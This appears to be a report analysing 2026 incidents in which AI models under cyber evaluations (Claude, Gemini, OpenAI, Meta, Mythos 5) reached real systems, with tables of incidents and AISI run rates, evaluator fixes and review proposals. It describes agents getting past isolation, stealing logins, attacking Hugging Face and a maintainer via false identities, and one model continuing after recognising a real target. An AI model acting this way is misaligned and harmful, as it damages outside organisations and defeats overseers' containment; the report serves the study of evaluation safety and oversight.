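| From April | Three Claude models, in Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Three organisations | Models stole login details from one and reached several hundred rows of its data, stole login details from another and used them to get further in, and compromised an application at the third |
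| May | Google's Gemini, in Irregular's tests | Three companies | The model got into all three companies' systems, then stopped |
| Announced in early August | A Meta model, in Irregular's tests | One company | The model broke into its systems; Meta gave no details |
| Announced on 4 August | An OpenAI model, in Irregular's tests | One website | The model broke in and used the site's login details; Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data |
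| 9–13 July | OpenAI's agents, in its own tests | Hugging Face and an application on the cloud platform Modal | Agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took limited private data and gained control of part of the application |
| 25–28 July | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in AISI's tests | Users of the software platform GitHub, and other outside parties | Agents took 19 unauthorised actions; AISI found no resulting harm |

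OpenAI's agents also got into the company's own research systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a group of its servers. Engadget reports that in May OpenAI's agents also attacked RubyGems, a community-run service that distributes software.

The cases had different causes. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they got past the controls. In Irregular's tests, developers told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. AISI deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) therefore treats the Irregular cases mainly as a failure to manage one supplier, rather than as four companies losing control of their models.

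That doesn't explain everything the models did once they were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, but rightly warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish this.

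#### How many organisations were affected

The victims in the Irregular rows add up to eight, but this probably counts one company several times. Irregular had given a fictional target a name that matched a real web address, and models from several developers attacked the real site. If that site is one of the victims for all four developers, the total is five. The developers haven't named the victims, so outsiders can't work out the true total.

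Irregular argues that the disclosures share one underlying problem and are "not materially separate incidents". It traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right, because each affected organisation needs its own warning and investigation, even if fixing the test once prevents further attacks.

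Victims may not notice an attack, either. Anthropic began reviewing its tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and identified its three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic checked 141,006 runs and found attacks in six of them, so a smaller sample could easily have missed the problem.

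Google didn't announce its incidents until September. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google thought disclosure was unnecessary because the affected companies had suffered no harm. Anthropic had already disclosed the problem with Irregular's tests by the end of July, so other evaluators probably knew about it. But for seven weeks the public didn't know the full number of developers and companies involved.

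#### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's report is unusually useful because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs on two ranges and found unauthorised actions in 10 of them:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

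We can't use these percentages to estimate how often the models would act this way elsewhere. Most of the 17 actions came from one long effort by a single agent. Later agents also found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring missed it for up to three days. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm on 28 July, which limited the damage.

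### What the evaluators changed

AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access instead of allowing it by default. It is adding finer controls on which outside systems an agent can reach, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that a task is solvable in the intended way. It is also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour.

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. If the most severe alarm goes off, staff should stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors with knowledge of that attack, and they might be slower to detect a different one.

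A team at OpenAI had seen warning signs of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in July didn't know how significant those signs were. Better monitoring won't help much if the people who see an alarm don't tell the people who can stop the test, so OpenAI has also set clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a run.

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July and has promised more monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers. Irregular disabled the affected test and is expanding its manual reviews. It also recommends rechecking fictional company names before each run, since someone may have registered a matching web address. Google worked with Irregular to change its testing process.

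Monitoring is difficult in these tests because the agents are supposed to attack something. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary runs would raise about 1,400 false alarms among Anthropic's 141,006 runs, which included only six real cases. In a test that is supposed to be offline, evaluators can treat any connection to the outside as an emergency, without having to judge whether a particular attack is part of the exercise.

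Clearer instructions also help. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports results from AISI's simulations, in which the agents could attack only imitations of public software projects. GPT-6 Astra attacked these imitations in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited it. At the lower rate, 10,000 runs with a real connection would still lead to about 40 attacks on outsiders, so evaluators also need technical barriers.

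Mathur reports that AISI ran all its Zero Energy tests without internet access, and according to cursdeguvernare.ro, it monitored the models' actions separately. If an agent in such a test attacks a system outside its task, it should reach only other parts of the simulation. AISI still has to check that the network is offline, because Anthropic and OpenAI both ran tests that they wrongly believed were offline.

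Zero Energy doesn't show how the Astra models would have performed with internet access. They might have finished sooner if they could have downloaded tools, and not being able to may partly explain why they built and repaired their own.

### Evaluators who depend on developers

Irregular builds and runs tests, and publishes assessments of models made by its own customers. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its clients. The company raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million. Irregular has a reason to avoid offending developers, who can take their business elsewhere, and a reason to make its own tests look reliable.

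Irregular's scores may still be accurate. Its report on GPT-6 Astra describes serious risks, which a company trying only to please OpenAI might have played down. But Irregular also praises OpenAI's "commitment to testing and security" in the report, and readers can't tell whether a more critical firm would have written the same thing.

The conflict is clearer in Irregular's account of its own failures. The company wrote in August that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google didn't confirm its incidents until September. The Record notes that the account doesn't say how many incidents there were. Woodward adds that it doesn't give dates, name the people responsible for the corrections or include criteria that outsiders could use to check them. Irregular may have had good reasons to protect its customers' information, but it built and ran the faulty test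 and also controls much of the evidence about it.

One organisation can build a test and another can run it. For example, SpecterOps helps build AISI's ranges, while AISI runs the models and publishes the results. This gives AISI a reason to look for mistakes in SpecterOps's work. But SpecterOps also sells dozens of ready-made attack scenarios. If an AI developer trained a model on scenarios that resembled AISI's, the model's score could rise more than its ability to attack unfamiliar networks. AISI would need to know which designs SpecterOps had reused.

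A government institute depends on developers for access to their models, though not for fees. A company that dislikes a published result could give the institute less time with its next model or refuse to switch off the safeguards. AISI was willing to report its own mistakes in its public account of the July incident, which also names the models from both developers. A legal right to test new models would make AISI's access less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

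The developer can also limit an outside review by deciding what it covers. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to study the Hugging Face attack. They published 91 pages, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7–13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warning signs in May or the agents' later progress through OpenAI's systems. For those events, the public relies much more on OpenAI's account of its own conduct.

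### Checking results without publishing the methods

Outsiders can check an evaluation even if its transcripts stay private. Anthropic has been arranging for METR to review its three incidents, using all the transcripts and some access to the models involved. METR could then check whether Anthropic counted the incidents correctly and described the models' behaviour fairly. Anthropic also promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript, which would let other researchers compare at least part of its account with the evidence.

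AISI intends to have METR review its 122 runs as well. The two organisations were still deciding what the review would cover when AISI announced it. The OpenAI case is a good reason to let the reviewer ask for more records and choose which dates to examine, since the most important mistakes may have happened before the incident began.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that it would review how it approves outside tests, including requests for internet access and weaker safeguards. It also planned to discuss shared practices with national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers. Irregular wants organisations to agree in advance on how to share sensitive evidence such as transcripts. Such agreements could save time after an incident, because companies would otherwise need to ask their lawyers what they may share and with whom.

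A reviewer could check a random sample of ordinary test results. Suppose Irregular had scored 11 of its 226 FrontierCyber challenges incorrectly, or about 5%. A reviewer who examined 30 challenges would have an 80% chance of including at least one of the errors. The reviewer should choose the sample, because a company choosing its own might avoid the doubtful cases. Visiting the company to examine the challenges on its secure computers would also be safer than sending copies to another organisation.

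An evaluator can also prove that it didn't change a private test after seeing the results by publishing a cryptographic hash of the tasks and scoring rules before testing. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character in the file gives a different string, and in practice nobody can reconstruct a large test from its hash. A reviewer who later sees the original files can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. This would reveal a change to the scoring rules, but the reviewer would still have to judge whether the rules were fair.

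A second evaluator could then run some of the private tasks with its own staff and scaffold. The developer would have to give both evaluators the same version of the model, and the first evaluator would have to trust the second with its tasks. Neither evaluator would have to publish a working attack, and a large difference between their scores would show that at least one result depended on how its evaluator ran the test.
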